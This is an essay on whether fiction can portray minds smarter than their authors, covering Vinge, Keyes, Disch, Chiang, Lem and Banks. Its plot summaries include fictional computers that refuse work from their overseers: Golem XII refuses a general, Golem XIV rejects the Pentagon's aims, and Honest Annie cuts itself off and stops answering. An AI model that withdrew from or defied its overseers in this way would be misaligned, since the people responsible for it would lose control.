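Keeping everyone asleep until the singularity is over works best once. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke, Vinge mentioned another workaround, a disaster big enough to send civilisation back to a lower level of technology. But he also loved stories of interstellar empires, and thought that by the time anyone could build one, humans would no longer be in charge.

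For *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge changed the laws of nature. The novel divides the galaxy into regions called the Zones of Thought, which determine what minds and machines can do. The limits are strictest near the centre and loosen towards the edge.

| Zone, from the centre outwards | Human-level intelligence | Faster-than-light travel | Superhuman intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | No | No | No |
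| Slow Zone | Yes | No | No |
| Beyond | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transcend | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, Vinge explains that the Zones turn the singularity into a place instead of a date. Humans and superhuman minds exist at the same time in his galaxy, whereas in an ordinary history of the future the superhuman minds would replace the humans. Traders in the Beyond can fly faster than light and do business with thousands of species, but any species that builds a superhuman mind has to do so in the Transcend. One character compares the lower Zones to the deep sea. Beings at the surface are superior to the creatures at the bottom but can't easily reach them, although the surface beings sometimes fish there and poison sometimes sinks to the bottom.

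The Zones also give the characters somewhere to run, because a superhuman enemy gets less capable the further it pursues them towards the centre. Vinge acknowledged to Lightspeed that the Zones rest on a "magical assumption". He thought they had nothing to do with how a real singularity would go.

### What does the novel show of its Powers?

The novel does not keep the superhuman minds of the Transcend, which it calls Powers, entirely out of view. As Alan Brown (2017) summarises the plot in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, human explorers searching an ancient archive at the bottom of the Transcend wake a malevolent intelligence, later called the Blight. One of their ships escapes towards the Slow Zone, carrying sleeping children and something that might stop the Blight.

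Ravna, a human librarian in the Beyond, meets Pham Nuwen, a man whom a Power called the Old One has put together from the remains of a dead spaceman. She discovers that the Old One can speak to her through him, as if he were a computer terminal. A Power talking to humans has to use words they understand, so Vinge only had to write what it says to them.

Vinge's superhuman intelligence gives very simple explanations. In a conversation he described to Gizmodo, it refuses to help the humans against the Blight, comparing itself to a homeowner whose neighbour is poisoning the plants. The neighbour has told it to go away, and it doesn't want to get into a shooting match, so the humans will have to put up with him. Readers can't tell whether this is its actual reason or the kind of thing one tells a child, so Vinge never had to invent a better reason.

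Vinge shows the Blight mainly through the results of its actions. It absorbs whole civilisations, attacks the communications centre where Ravna works and destroys the Old One. Vinge thus kills off a Power, as Beresford killed off Victor. The Blight isn't even a particularly impressive Power. Vinge called it a "bottom feeder" that survives at the lower boundary of the Transcend, where there are also beings like superintelligent plants.

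His next novel in the series, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), left out the Powers. It takes place about 30,000 years earlier, before computers have become sentient, according to Salon (1999). Vinge presented the ideas behind it in a talk called "What if the Singularity does not happen?". He recommended that writers with a firm idea of the future also work out a plausible future in which they are wrong.

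### *Accelerando* goes further

When Lightspeed asked Vinge which fiction had treated the singularity best, he chose *Accelerando* (2005) by Charles Stross, calling it probably "the most courageous walkthrough". Stross follows three generations of one family, decade by decade from the 2010s, as computers and enhanced minds take over the economy and then the solar system. He does this without putting his characters to sleep or changing the laws of physics.

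Vinge also recalled Stross saying that, by the time the story reached the 2070s, he was no longer seriously claiming to describe what a world after the singularity would be like. Vinge suspected Stross's reason was that things would by then have gone beyond what present-day writers or readers could understand.

Even Stross keeps some distance from the most advanced minds. In the later chapters, humanity's superintelligent descendants, whom the family calls the Vile Offspring, dismantle the inner planets to build computers. The family stays out of their way. Readers learn what the Offspring are doing to Mercury and Venus, but the scenes and conversations are among people who fear them. Stross also uses Campbell's option of disguise, since another superior mind spends most of the book as the family's robot cat.

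### Unable to write them, or unwilling?

All this seems to support Vinge's Law, because authors who could write superhuman minds presumably wouldn't go to such lengths to avoid writing them. But an author may also hide such a mind because it would ruin the story. A plot needs somebody who wants something and might not get it. If the Old One could easily defeat the Blight, Ravna would have nothing to do.

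Vinge gave both reasons in the same interview. He told Blaschke that it was hard to write realistically about such futures because neither he nor his audience was "post-human". He also said that authors keep superhuman intelligences offstage so that they can still tell a story about "human-size characters".

The two reasons are easier to separate in characters who have only power or only cleverness. Superman's thoughts are usually easy to write, yet his writers made him vulnerable to kryptonite. A genie may be no brighter than the person who rubs the lamp, but the storyteller still limits him to granting three wishes. So weakening a superhuman, killing him or sending him away doesn't show that the author couldn't write his thoughts.

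Victor Stott is clever but not powerful. He has no money, weapons or plans, and Chiang doubts that he would ever have done anything, however long he lived. Beresford could have let him talk for thirty pages in Challis's library without damaging the plot. This might have bored some readers, but Beresford described so many cricket matches that he can't have been very worried about that. The better explanation for leaving the talk out is that Beresford was unable to write it.

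The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction criticizes fiction for usually making readers take a character's superior intelligence on trust, but it credits Taine's *Seeds of Life* with giving a vivid sense of how De Soto's mind works. If so, Taine didn't end De Soto's career to hide his thinking. He may have done it to save the world in the last chapter, or because, as Chiang notes, writers have punished characters who overreach since *The Epic of Gilgamesh*. However, a character's thinking can be vivid without being superhuman. "John Taine" was the pen name of Eric Temple Bell, a professor of mathematics, and on Yudkowsky's version of the law, a cleverer author can write a cleverer character.

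*A Fire Upon the Deep* offers a more direct comparison, because it contains two kinds of alien mind. The Tines are doglike creatures who are intelligent only in packs, so each person is a group of about five to eight animals. Vinge tells much of the story from inside these group minds, and found them easy to write about, partly because readers already know how dogs behave. He never takes readers inside the Blight or the Old One in the same way, although a war between two Powers would have had plenty of conflict. Readers evidently accept nonhuman characters who are about as intelligent as they are and fear the same sorts of things. This suggests that Vinge stayed out of the Powers' minds because of their intelligence, though he may also have thought that readers wouldn't care what happened to them.

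Campbell's influence can't explain the whole pattern, because Beresford, Hamilton and Stapledon had all found ways to avoid superhuman minds before he became an editor in 1937. He went on to edit the leading magazine in the field for decades, and later writers might have avoided such minds because he told them to.

These examples are also a biased sample, because Vinge and Chiang were looking for ways to avoid the problem. Other writers faced it directly. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says Ian Watson partly succeeded, in several 1970s novels, in evoking a supermind that thinks more by analogy than in logical steps. But it calls the leaps of logic made by A. E. van Vogt's hero in *The World of Null-A* often incomprehensible and "on the face of it rather silly". Frank Herbert relied on enigmatic hints, as if he knew more than he was telling.

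A fairer test would take every story with a superhuman character from, say, twenty years of magazines, whether or not it hides the character's mind. A researcher would record how intelligent each character is meant to be, how much power the character has, whether there is an equally capable opponent, and how much reasoning the author shows. If authors hide these minds to protect their plots, they should show more reasoning when the character is in prison or faces an equal. If they hide them because they can't write them, they should show less reasoning as the character gets smarter, even when the character is harmless.

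Writers' abandoned drafts would help too. Failed attempts to narrate from inside a superhuman mind would suggest that the author wanted to portray such a mind but couldn't. So would failed attempts at a letter or lecture by a superhuman character, since neither needs a plot.

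## Can a narrator who grows more intelligent show it on the page?

Several authors did publish stories written from inside a mind as it became superhuman. Most began with an animal or a person of limited intelligence, which, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, keeps the higher intelligence from being hopelessly out of reach. In Bertram Atkey's "Slave of the Pit" (1921), a blow to the head turns a dull labourer into something close to a genius. The change nearly wrecks his marriage before a second blow cures him. Vinge likewise started with a chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!".

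Four later stories closely follow a character who becomes more intelligent, and three of them are narrated by that character. None is told by a puzzled family friend, so their authors had to report the character's thoughts.

### Charlie Gordon's spelling

Daniel Keyes published "Flowers for Algernon" as a story in 1959 and expanded it into a novel in 1966. Both consist of reports that Charlie Gordon, a man with an IQ of 68, writes before and after an operation that his doctors had tried only on animals, including a mouse called Algernon. In the early reports, which he heads "progris riport", he spells by ear, joins clauses with "and", and describes things he doesn't understand, such as an inkblot test in which he sees only ink.

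After the operation his spelling improves gradually, and readers can watch him learn punctuation over a few short entries. When his teacher explains the comma, he puts one after nearly every word. She then explains the other punctuation marks, and he happily scatters them through his sentences at random. Soon afterwards he is punctuating correctly.

Charlie's understanding of people also improves, until it catches up with the reader's. At first he reports that the men at work laugh a lot when he is around, and he takes this as proof that they like him. Readers see at once that the men are mocking him, but Charlie only realizes it weeks later, and he is ashamed.

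All this is better evidence than Watson's praise of Holmes, because readers can see Charlie's spelling for themselves. But once his spelling and commas are correct, they can't show any further progress. After that, Keyes has to rely on what Charlie knows that other people don't.

He does this most memorably in a scene that Ryan Berger describes in Reactor's *The Rat Race* (2024). About three months after the operation, Professor Nemur, who leads the project, is explaining the biology of Charlie's original disability to other scientists. Charlie interrupts to ask about Rahajamati, who has just published a new theory of enzyme fusion in the *Hindu Journal of Psychopathology*. Nobody has heard of him, and nobody has translated the journal. Charlie refutes much of what Nemur has said, then questions the professors about the languages they read until they admit they have read nothing in any non-European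 language. He decides both men he had looked up to are frauds.

Keyes didn't need to know any biochemistry to write this. He made up Rahajamati and the journal, and he could give the theory any name he liked, because no reader can check it. Readers can check the argument that a scientist can't answer a paper he can't read, which is good but ordinary. Charlie's languages mainly show that he has learned a great deal, but they are also a sign of intelligence because he couldn't spell "progress" three months earlier.

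Berger also notices that Charlie treats the professors the way other people used to treat him, and calls this a small man's attempt at dominance. So when Charlie is most intelligent, an attentive reader can understand his motives better than he does.

Charlie's greatest achievement is a paper in which he concludes that the more the operation raises someone's intelligence, the faster the improvement will disappear. This conclusion soon proves correct. Keyes prints it and Charlie's letter about the paper, but not the research, which Charlie sends separately. Readers see Charlie's spelling, feelings and quarrels directly, but only the results of his science.

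The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the story's glimpse of what genius must feel like "surprisingly convincing". This is praise for Charlie's experience rather than his reasoning, and it seems deserved. Most readers have had the pleasure of suddenly understanding something, and Keyes gives Charlie that pleasure again and again. But as James Wallace Harris points out in Classics of Science Fiction, Charlie only reaches the maximum of skills that people already have. His IQ peaks at 185, which on the usual scale corresponds to about one person in 140 million, or some twenty people in the world of 1959. Real tests can't measure so finely, but the figure puts Charlie among the cleverest people alive rather than beyond them. If Keyes was much less clever than that, he did write a character smarter than himself, though he did so without writing the paper.

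### Is difficult prose a sign of intelligence?

Thomas M. Disch left himself less room to show a narrator growing more intelligent in *Camp Concentration*, serialised in *New Worlds* in 1967. Louis Sacchetti starts as a published poet with an IQ of 160, so improved spelling can't signal his progress. An essayist jokes in *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* that this left Sacchetti space to grow into Disch's own 190.

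Sacchetti is a conscientious objector whom the American government moves from an ordinary prison to the secret Camp Archimedes, where General Humphrey Haast hopes to create more intelligent Americans. James Davis Nicoll explains in *Five Cautionary SF Tales About Enhanced Intelligence* (2023) that the general infects prisoners with a strain of syphilis that raises their intelligence and kills them within a year. Haast's staff ask Sacchetti to observe the other prisoners and keep a journal. By the time he learns that the treatment is fatal, he has already received it.

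The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits Disch with prose whose "increasing richness and difficulty" reflect the narrator's growing intelligence. Charlie's improving spelling works the same way at a lower level of intelligence, but it is stronger evidence. It shows that he has gained a skill he lacked, while prose can be difficult for many reasons. Charlie's first reports are difficult too. Syphilis can damage the brain, so a reader who can't follow a page of Sacchetti's journal might attribute it to delirium. The difficulty could also be a matter of style, since *New Worlds* published plenty of dense, allusive fiction in the 1960s.

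George Saunders later separated eloquence from intelligence in his story "Escape from Spiderhead" (2010). Researchers drip a drug called Verbaluce into the narrator, and his eloquence rises and falls with the dose. The drug lets him say more about what he sees, but it doesn't make him a genius.

One way to judge a difficult passage is to put it into plain words. If the plain version is just as short and leaves nothing out, only the vocabulary was difficult, and Oppenheimer's thesaurus experiments suggest that readers will think less of the writer for it. If the plain version has to be three times as long because each phrase had several meanings, the writer has said more in fewer words. That takes ability, but Disch, who was a poet himself, had it without the treatment. He could also spend as long as he liked on a sentence that Sacchetti supposedly wrote quickly in a prison journal.

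Readers can check some of the book's reasoning for themselves. Sacchetti defends art and life against Dr. Skilliman, a scientist who takes over the project and hates both. In a speech that Reactor quotes, Skilliman says Milton seems to sympathise with Satan in *Paradise Lost* because Hell is more interesting and "closer to the facts we know". This holds up rather well against the poem. William Blake had made the first half of the point in about 1790, when he wrote that Milton was of the Devil's party without knowing it. Disch borrowed a good idea and added a bleak twist, and the result is clever but not superhuman.

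Skilliman wins these debates, and the more Sacchetti learns, the harder he finds it to defend his side. Berger thinks Disch was using superintelligence to make pessimism more than an opinion. This depends heavily on intelligence that Disch only asserts, since he wrote both men's lines and decided who would run out of answers. A reader who thinks of a better reply than Sacchetti's has no reason to accept that a greater mind would have given in.

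The cleverest thing anybody does in the novel happens out of sight. Mordecai, a prisoner whom Sacchetti believes dead, has escaped his dying body by swapping minds with one of the men in charge. The prisoners built the device for the swap in the camp's laboratory, using a nonverbal language they had invented. Even Sacchetti, the genius who narrates the book, doesn't know about this until the end, when Disch reveals it without showing the language or how the device works.

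### Everyone at once

In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), the Earth drifts out of a field that has slowed nerve cells for millions of years. Within weeks, every animal on the planet is about five times as intelligent, according to a reader's summary posted under Nicoll's article.

An IQ test could not record such a change for long. Testers set the average score at 100, so if everybody improved equally, a newly adjusted test would give people their old scores. Keyes could compare Charlie with his professors, but Anderson's professors have changed too, so he can compare them only with the reader. He partly solves this by following people who started at different levels. Archie Brock, a farmhand with an intellectual disability, comes to think roughly as well as other people used to, while Peter Corinth, a physicist, goes far beyond that level. Anderson writes Brock's chapters much as Keyes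 would later write Charlie's middle reports.

Anderson compresses the speech of people like Corinth. They can guess most of what another person means from a gesture, a glance or a tone of voice, so they say only the words the listener couldn't guess. Anderson prints those words and explains the rest to the reader, often in parentheses. In a made-up example, one engineer says "Tuesday?" and another shrugs. The text would add that the first is asking whether the engine can be ready by Tuesday, although he knows his colleague's child is ill, and that the second will try but would rather not promise.

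Conversational shorthand works in fiction because people already use it. A couple married for thirty years can settle an argument with one raised eyebrow. Readers recognise the habit and can imagine a world where everyone communicates this way. It also makes the characters seem quick, since they use a word and a shrug where others would need about forty words.

But the words in parentheses are ordinary English. If they give the whole meaning, an unchanged person could have had the same thought and just taken longer to say it. Any meaning they leave out doesn't reach the reader. Anderson has therefore shown a faster conversation and only asserted that the thoughts are better.

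Anderson is more persuasive about how the change feels. Jean Lamb, commenting on Berger's article, contrasts a single professional woman in the novel, who takes the change in her stride, with a woman brought up to be a housewife, who is terrified by it. Readers can share the second woman's fear of having thoughts she never wanted, even if they don't know what those thoughts are. Anderson also makes good use of a temporary loss of intelligence. Corinth and a colleague run back into the field while testing a new starship, and for a while they are only as intelligent as they used to be and can't work the controls. Readers can't understand the controls either, so for once they are in the same position as the characters.

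### The stages of "Understand"

Ted Chiang published "Understand" in 1991. In the notes to his first collection, he traced the story to a remark by his college roommate, who was reading Sartre's *Nausea*, a novel whose hero finds everything meaningless. The roommate wondered what it would be like to find meaning in everything. Chiang began to think about the point at which quantitative improvements, such as better memory and faster pattern recognition, become a different way of thinking.

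His narrator is Leon Greco, a designer of holograms who falls through ice and nearly drowns. Doctors bring him out of a deep coma with a drug called hormone K, which restores damaged neurons, as David's Book World summarises it, and the drug turns out to raise his intelligence as well. He manages to get more of it than his doctors intended. His reports become steadily harder to check:

| Stage | What Greco reports | What readers can check |
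|---|---|---|
| Memory | He can repeat fourteen digits | They can try it themselves; most people manage about seven |
| Strategy | He fools the agents who are chasing him | The whole trick |
| Art | He writes a poem like *Finnegans Wake* multiplied by Pound's *Cantos* | A description, but not one line |
| Language | He designs one that can express all of mathematics | Its aims, but not one word |
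| Self-redesign | He watches his own mind work and rewrites it | A few comparisons |
| Meeting an equal | He and a rival exchange discoveries | How many words each man uses |

The best reasoning shown in the story is the trick Greco plays on the agents. He plants a program in the computer that holds driving-licence records, so that it supplies a false picture whenever anyone requests his. Then he tells the agents what he has done, because he wants them to think he is vain, which hides what he really cares about. They see no reason for him to reveal it, so they conclude that he couldn't resist boasting and that they can exploit his vanity. Readers can follow each step and see why it should work, but a good confidence trickster could also have thought of it.

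Chiang first stops showing Greco's work when he gets to the poem. Greco does mention one technique, making new words by putting existing ones through the declensions of another language, but *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* says Joyce had already done this in *Finnegans Wake*. The essay argues that too much detail reveals the normal human being speaking through Greco. Chiang could have printed a page of impressive nonsense, but according to the essay, this would have been neither smart nor polite of Greco if he is addressing ordinary people. It also wouldn't have helped, because readers can't tell a poem beyond their understanding from a meaningless one.

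Greco then decides that existing languages are too vague for his thoughts. He plans to rebuild logic from its smallest parts and produce a language in which every equation has an equivalent sentence. In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, Crockett (2025) asked Chiang whether a better language was possible. Chiang said that modern linguistics regards the old dream of a perfect language as nonsensical, because the link between a word and its meaning is arbitrary. He added that mathematics is useful because it is limited, and that it would stop being mathematics if it were stretched to cover politics and pillow talk. Chiang knows that a perfect language is impossible but remains fascinated by the idea. He let his character achieve something very close to what he believes nobody can do, which was possible only because he left the language itself out of the story.

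After his fourth dose, Greco finishes the language and uses it to redesign himself. In a passage quoted by Goodreads' *Understand Quotes*, he says that he knows exactly how he knows things, how he knows that, and so on without end. He grasps this series "by apprehending the limit" instead of going through it step by step. In mathematics, nobody can finish adding ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, but anyone who sees the pattern knows that the total approaches 1. The comparison helps readers imagine what Greco means, but it isn't evidence that he has done it, since he never says what the terms of his series are. Chiang himself treats this kind of self-improvement as fiction. He told TIME that a computer that can make itself smarter is "a really interesting story idea", but he objects to people discussing it as something that will actually happen.

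The essayist says readers believe Greco because people tend to trust a narrator, and that the only independent proof of his account is the quality of his language. The government describes Greco as a dangerous escaped mental patient. The essayist considers reading the story that way, with hormone K as a deluded man's name for some everyday pill, and finds this fun but not plausible. Still, almost nothing on the page rules it out, because Greco himself reports all his triumphs, whereas Charlie's doctors could show a sceptic his early reports.

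### Twelve words that Chiang didn't print

Greco eventually discovers that another patient, Reynolds, has had the same treatment. Reynolds announces himself by making the prices of five of Greco's shares dip at the same moment. The companies' initials are an anagram of GRECO. If every letter were equally common, five companies picked at random would produce those letters in some order about once in 99,000 tries, so Greco is right to take it as a message. A patient reader can check the anagram, and Chiang could have devised it easily, but neither is true of the method Reynolds used to move the share prices.

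Greco cares only about beautiful knowledge, while Reynolds wants to use his mind to save the world, and each is in the other's way. They agree to share some discoveries before they fight. Chiang describes one exchange without printing any of the words. Reynolds says five words that contain a revolutionary insight into sociology, and Greco answers with seven. Four of Greco's words state how his own version of the insight differs, and the other three give a consequence that isn't obvious.

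This is Anderson's compressed speech without the parentheses. It is possible in principle, but only because of what the listener already knows. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word strings, which is enough to pick one theory out of an enormous list but far too few to spell out a new one. A mathematician might give a colleague a whole proof by saying "try induction", if the colleague can do the rest. Greco understands Reynolds because he has already had nearly the same insight. Printing the five words would not have enlightened readers who lacked that insight, and Chiang may well never have devised them.

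The fight mixes things readers can follow with things they can't. Each man has considered a thousand crude attacks, such as nerve poison on the doorknobs, and dismissed them because the other would expect them. Only preparations that the other couldn't predict will matter. This reasoning is sound, and it is also convenient for an author, since readers can't complain that they didn't foresee the winning move. Greco first tries to make the blood vessels in Reynolds's brain burst. Reynolds has never studied this kind of attack but works out a defence within a second. He then speaks a single command, "Understand". Greco realises from clues Reynolds planted earlier what the command will do to his mind, and this understanding triggers it. The trap's structure is clear and rather elegant, but its contents would have to be a thought that destroys whoever completes it.

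The duel is also evidence about whether authors hide superhuman minds only to protect their plots. Greco faces an equal, so Chiang could have included their conversation about sociology without spoiling the suspense. He described the tactics in some detail but left out the ideas, which suggests that he couldn't supply them.

### How readers judge the climb

Many readers find "Understand" convincing anyway. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that the conflict rises to "dizzying levels of abstract cognition". A commenter in MetaFilter's *The sublime science fiction of Ted Chiang* (2022) says that superhumanly smart characters are very hard to write unless the author is up to the task, and that Chiang is. One of Nicoll's readers disagrees about such stories in general, and has mostly found them convincing when someone other than the enhanced person narrates.

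Readers who are convinced are probably responding to the character's progress. Somebody who has watched Charlie go from "progris riport" to correcting his professors has a strong sense of how fast his intelligence is growing, and will tend to imagine the growth continuing. Greco's early feats prepare readers for his later ones in the same way. But most of the steps that Keyes, Anderson and Chiang show in full are at or below the level of an intelligent adult, where the writers knew what they were describing. They make readers feel the distance between one of these levels and the next, and leave them to assume that the higher levels are just as far apart.

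A researcher could test this by giving one group of readers all of "Flowers for Algernon" and another group only the reports from Charlie's peak, with no mention of an operation, then asking both how intelligent the writer is. If the first group saw a genius and the second saw an articulate, bad-tempered academic, the difference would have come from the earlier pages. The researcher could repeat the test with Greco, although without the hospital scenes some readers might agree with the government's view of him.

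Keyes also shows Charlie's decline. Charlie learns from his own discovery that it is coming, and his reports then show him losing, one after another, the abilities that readers saw him gain. He can no longer understand the paper he wrote. He loses his punctuation, and then his spelling. In the last lines he asks somebody to put flowers on the mouse's grave, and misspells "flowers".

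## Can a nonhuman superintelligence be given a voice?

Charlie Gordon and Leon Greco both start out human, so readers can compare their later reports with their earlier ones. A mind that was never human has no earlier human reports for comparison. If it talks like a person, readers may wonder what is superhuman about it, and if it doesn't, they may not understand it.

"Golem XIV", by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), consists mainly of two lectures that a superhuman computer gives to an audience of scientists. Lem published parts of it in 1973 and the complete work in 1981.

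### Forged papers

Lem surrounds Golem with documents in *Imaginary Magnitude*, a collection of introductions to books that don't exist. The foreword, supposedly published in 2047, is by Irving T. Creve, a researcher at MIT. He explains that the American military spent $276 billion on a series of computers meant to plan its wars. Golem XII refused to work with a general after measuring his intelligence. Its replacement, Golem XIV, announced that it had no interest in the Pentagon's doctrines or in America's place in the world. A few congressmen saved it from demolition, and the Pentagon lent it to MIT permanently. The other documents include an introduction by a retired general, a page of instructions for first-time visitors, and an afterword by Richard Popp.

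Lem (1984) recalled that as a schoolboy he made passports, diplomas and permits that gave him riches and unlimited authority in an imaginary country. A boy can forge a general's pass without knowing how to command an army, because he only needs to know what a pass looks like. Creve's foreword supplies Golem's credentials in the same way. The designers wanted a machine with an IQ of 450 to 500 "centiles", although centiles stop at 100. If Lem meant ordinary IQ points, a score of 450 would occur in about one person in 10¹²⁰, on the same scale that puts Charlie's peak at about one in 140 million. No test could establish such a score, so the number is only an assertion of Golem's intelligence.

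One of Creve's anecdotes works better. Golem tells T. Vroedel, a 22-year-old doctoral student, "You will become a computer", apparently meaning that he will become somebody. Elsewhere in *Imaginary Magnitude*, the sample pages of an encyclopaedia of the future describe Vroedel as one of the greatest living mathematicians. A reader who remembers the name can see that the forecast came true, but Lem could easily arrange this because he wrote both texts.

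### Why does Golem speak so plainly?

Creve says most of what Golem has told the scientists is unsuitable for publication, either because nobody alive would understand it or because it requires too much specialist knowledge. A complete edition of the conversations would fill about 6,700 large pages. The book therefore contains only the pages that people can follow, and those are the only ones Lem could have written.

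Golem also simplifies what it says. *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej* (Owczarek, 2019) quotes a remark that it has to take care not to go beyond what we can understand. Golem has no personality of its own and adopts one to talk to people. In a comment on his official website, Lem.pl, Lem says that while writing the lecture he concluded that a brain could exist without a character. This is why Golem says that simulating a particular character would constrain its mind, so playing the arrogant, joking lecturer whom readers meet makes it less intelligent.

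According to the instructions for visitors, Golem thinks more than a million times faster than a person and can compose an hour's talk in seconds. During that hour, it has the equivalent of about 114 years of human thinking time to itself. The Powers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* also talk down to people, but in brief conversations. Golem lectures for page after page, so Lem had to give it many things worth saying.

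### What does Golem teach?

The first lecture is about humanity. It rests on three laws of evolution, which Lem.pl's *Votum separatum* quotes:

1. "The meaning of the transmitter is the transmission." An organism exists to pass on its genetic code, and natural selection has no interest in any other kind of progress.
2. "Species originate from a mistaken mistake." The code copies itself imperfectly, and although some errors cause disease, others lead to new species.
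3. "The construction is less perfect than what constructs." The bodies that the code builds have become worse designs as they have become more complicated.

The third law is the surprising one. According to Owczarek, Lem thought that microorganisms living on sunlight came close to perfection, because they are almost immortal and make their own food. On this view, a human body is no better than a single cell at keeping itself in working order, and it is so complicated that evolution had to make up for the bad design by producing intelligence to coordinate it. Golem urges people to take over from evolution and redesign themselves, even though the result would no longer be human.

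Lem shows Golem's reasoning here, so readers can argue with it. They could object that a microbe may be a more efficient machine than a person, but it can't see an asteroid coming, so which of them is more perfect depends on what you want done. The lecture is clever and unsettling, and it was ahead of most of its readers. Lem noted that he published Golem's most startling idea, the one about genes, three years before Richard Dawkins made it famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). But the biologists William Hamilton and George Williams had already developed the gene-centered view of evolution in the 1960s, and Dawkins built on their work.

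The second lecture, the forty-third in Golem's series, is about Golem itself. Golem argues that human reason has always served to keep a body alive, and that people thought it was free because they had never met a mind that didn't have to do this. Golem criticises the philosophers Kant, Husserl and Heidegger for assuming that any reason must match human reason. Owczarek doubts the more extreme part of this argument, because some human mental abilities work only through the body.

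Golem then describes levels of intelligence above its own. It can't understand the thinking at the next level, any more than people can understand Golem's. Some of these higher minds may be at work between the stars, where nobody would recognise them as minds. Golem, like Lem, has to describe minds whose thoughts it can't supply.

### Whose thoughts are they?

Lem wrote on Lem.pl that he wanted Golem to consider topics that "slightly went over the boundary of human thought". He said Golem's views were generally his own, stated with more emphasis, though he didn't share some of them, such as the opinion that human emotions and the ethics of the Gospels are redundant. He aptly compared the book to a magnifying projector, which enlarges a picture without adding detail, and said that if you reduced its images you would find his own views.

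In a 1972 letter to his translator Michael Kandel, Lem said that putting his words into the mouth of a computer, as he did with Golem, let him say things he otherwise wouldn't dare to. This can help a writer who would otherwise discard good ideas for fear of looking foolish. *Votum separatum* points out that the lectures also bring together ideas scattered through Lem's essays and fiction, so Golem delivers in two sittings what Lem had worked out over many years.

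In a written interview, Csicsery-Ronay's *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts* (1986), Lem said that the mental life of his fictional geniuses was "all me", since he had nowhere else to get it from. He called these characters half-illusions. Hogarth, the mathematician in *His Master's Voice*, is famous for mathematical works that Lem never quotes, and Lem described such unquoted works as stage props. His own experience as a novelist had led him to something very like Yudkowsky's rule.

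Yet in the same answer Lem said that books can be smarter than their authors, and the way he worked suggests how. He seldom planned, and Hayles (1986) reports in *Space for Writing* that he felt he didn't know what would happen next in his own fiction. Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that he threw away whole drafts he disliked, including more than ten versions of one novel's first chapter, and often followed his wife's highly critical advice. He compared himself to a high-jumper who makes one complete attempt after another, but readers see only the version that succeeded.

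"Golem XIV" is good evidence that an author can't supply superhuman reasoning, because Lem had every reason to include some and says the thoughts were his own. It is weaker evidence about what readers will believe. In a review quoted on Lem.pl's *Golem XIV*, Joseph Francavilla writes that the computer "infinitely overshadows human intelligence". He may only be describing the premise, but he also calls its vision of the future of artificial intelligence breathtaking. Lem advised readers to take that vision with a grain of salt.

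### Why does Golem fall silent?

In the end Golem stops talking to people. Popp's afterword discusses possible reasons without settling on one, and Francavilla calls the departure inexplicable. The second lecture suggests an answer. If every level of intelligence is closed to the one below, a mind that climbs to the next level will have nothing more to say that its old audience could understand. Golem may also have tried to climb and failed.

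Golem's successor, Honest Annie, shows how hard it would be to distinguish a machine that has outgrown conversation from one that has broken down. Its builders gave it the potential to surpass every Golem, but after nine months of education it cut itself off from the outside world and stopped answering questions. The authorities reasonably suspected sabotage. Golem's silence is more impressive because its earlier lectures had already shown its intelligence.

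### Books that nobody can read

In another part of *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem introduces "A History of Bitic Literature", a five-volume academic study of writing by machines, supposedly published in Paris in 2009. The machines begin by inventing words and giving old ones new meanings, so that a "horseman" is a centaur and a "piglet" is a filthy rooming house.

Next, a group of machines that translate Dostoevsky into English writes a new Dostoevsky novel, *The Girl*, while resting. The scholars explain that in the machines' map of meanings, his works form a ring with a gap, which the machines closed. For Kafka, the same method produces only the final chapters of *The Castle*, because he had already reached the limits of what he could do.

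After that, the machines criticise human philosophy, and finally they write as if humanity didn't exist. People can still read the easier works of this last period, including a mathematics in which no number equals itself. They need other machines to interpret the harder ones, and the computing power required grows exponentially with the difficulty of the text. For the hardest works, people can't get even a vague idea of the contents.

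Lem gives plenty of examples of the early wordplay. He describes *The Girl* without quoting a line of it, and from the later period he gives only summaries and a few slogans. Chiang does much the same with Greco, showing less and less of his work as it gets better.

The encyclopaedia that mentions Vroedel prints some superhuman language. It explains that languages develop by compressing long descriptions into short names. We say "drive-in" instead of describing a business whose customers can stay in their cars. More advanced languages, called metalangs, compress much more. In the second metalang, the whole encyclopaedia entry on the subject reads, "The best in n-dighunk begins to creep into n-t-synclusdoche." An eight-word sentence in the third, the one Golem mostly uses, would take about 135 years to say in our language. At 150 words a minute without a break, that is more than ten billion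 words, or over a billion for each word of the original.

Nobody can learn the short version without first understanding the long one, which would take more than a lifetime. This is a good joke and a clear argument, because readers understand why the sentence is beyond them. Still, Lem could have used any other eight peculiar words without affecting the argument.

*Stanislaw Lem's Bitistics*, a 2026 post by the blogger lacker, compares the sentence about n-dighunk with one by Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic. Fable's sentence recommends itemising three losses in a "(P1)–(P3) chain" and transferring "the physical-chain trick". The blogger thinks Lem captured how alien AI thought and communication would be, and jokes that reading AI-written code changes can also seem to take longer than a lifetime.

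This is one person's impression, and the example doesn't support it very well. Fable was presumably referring to a chain and a trick from earlier in the same piece of work, as colleagues often do in notes to each other. A reader with the rest of the text could look those up, but nobody can look up "n-dighunk".

### Banks's talkative ships

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are about a society largely run by superhuman computers called Minds. Many Minds inhabit starships with names such as *Of Course I Still Love You*. They gossip, sulk and tease, and are often the funniest characters in the books.

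Banks kept the Minds' serious thinking out of their conversations with people. In his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994), he explained that the Minds work largely in hyperspace, where light travels faster. In *Excession* (1996), they spend their free time exploring imaginary universes whose laws they have invented, a pastime they call Infinite Fun. Talking to people takes up a tiny part of a Mind's attention, and readers don't hear about the rest, much as a toddler chatting with his mother doesn't hear about the contract she is reading.

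This explains why Minds sound human when they talk to humans. But in *Excession* they also send each other long messages, with no human listening, and there they sound like witty civil servants plotting against a rival department. Banks could be translating for his readers, as a novelist does with characters who speak French. Even so, the Minds are plotting about politics, and a clever human could follow and join in.

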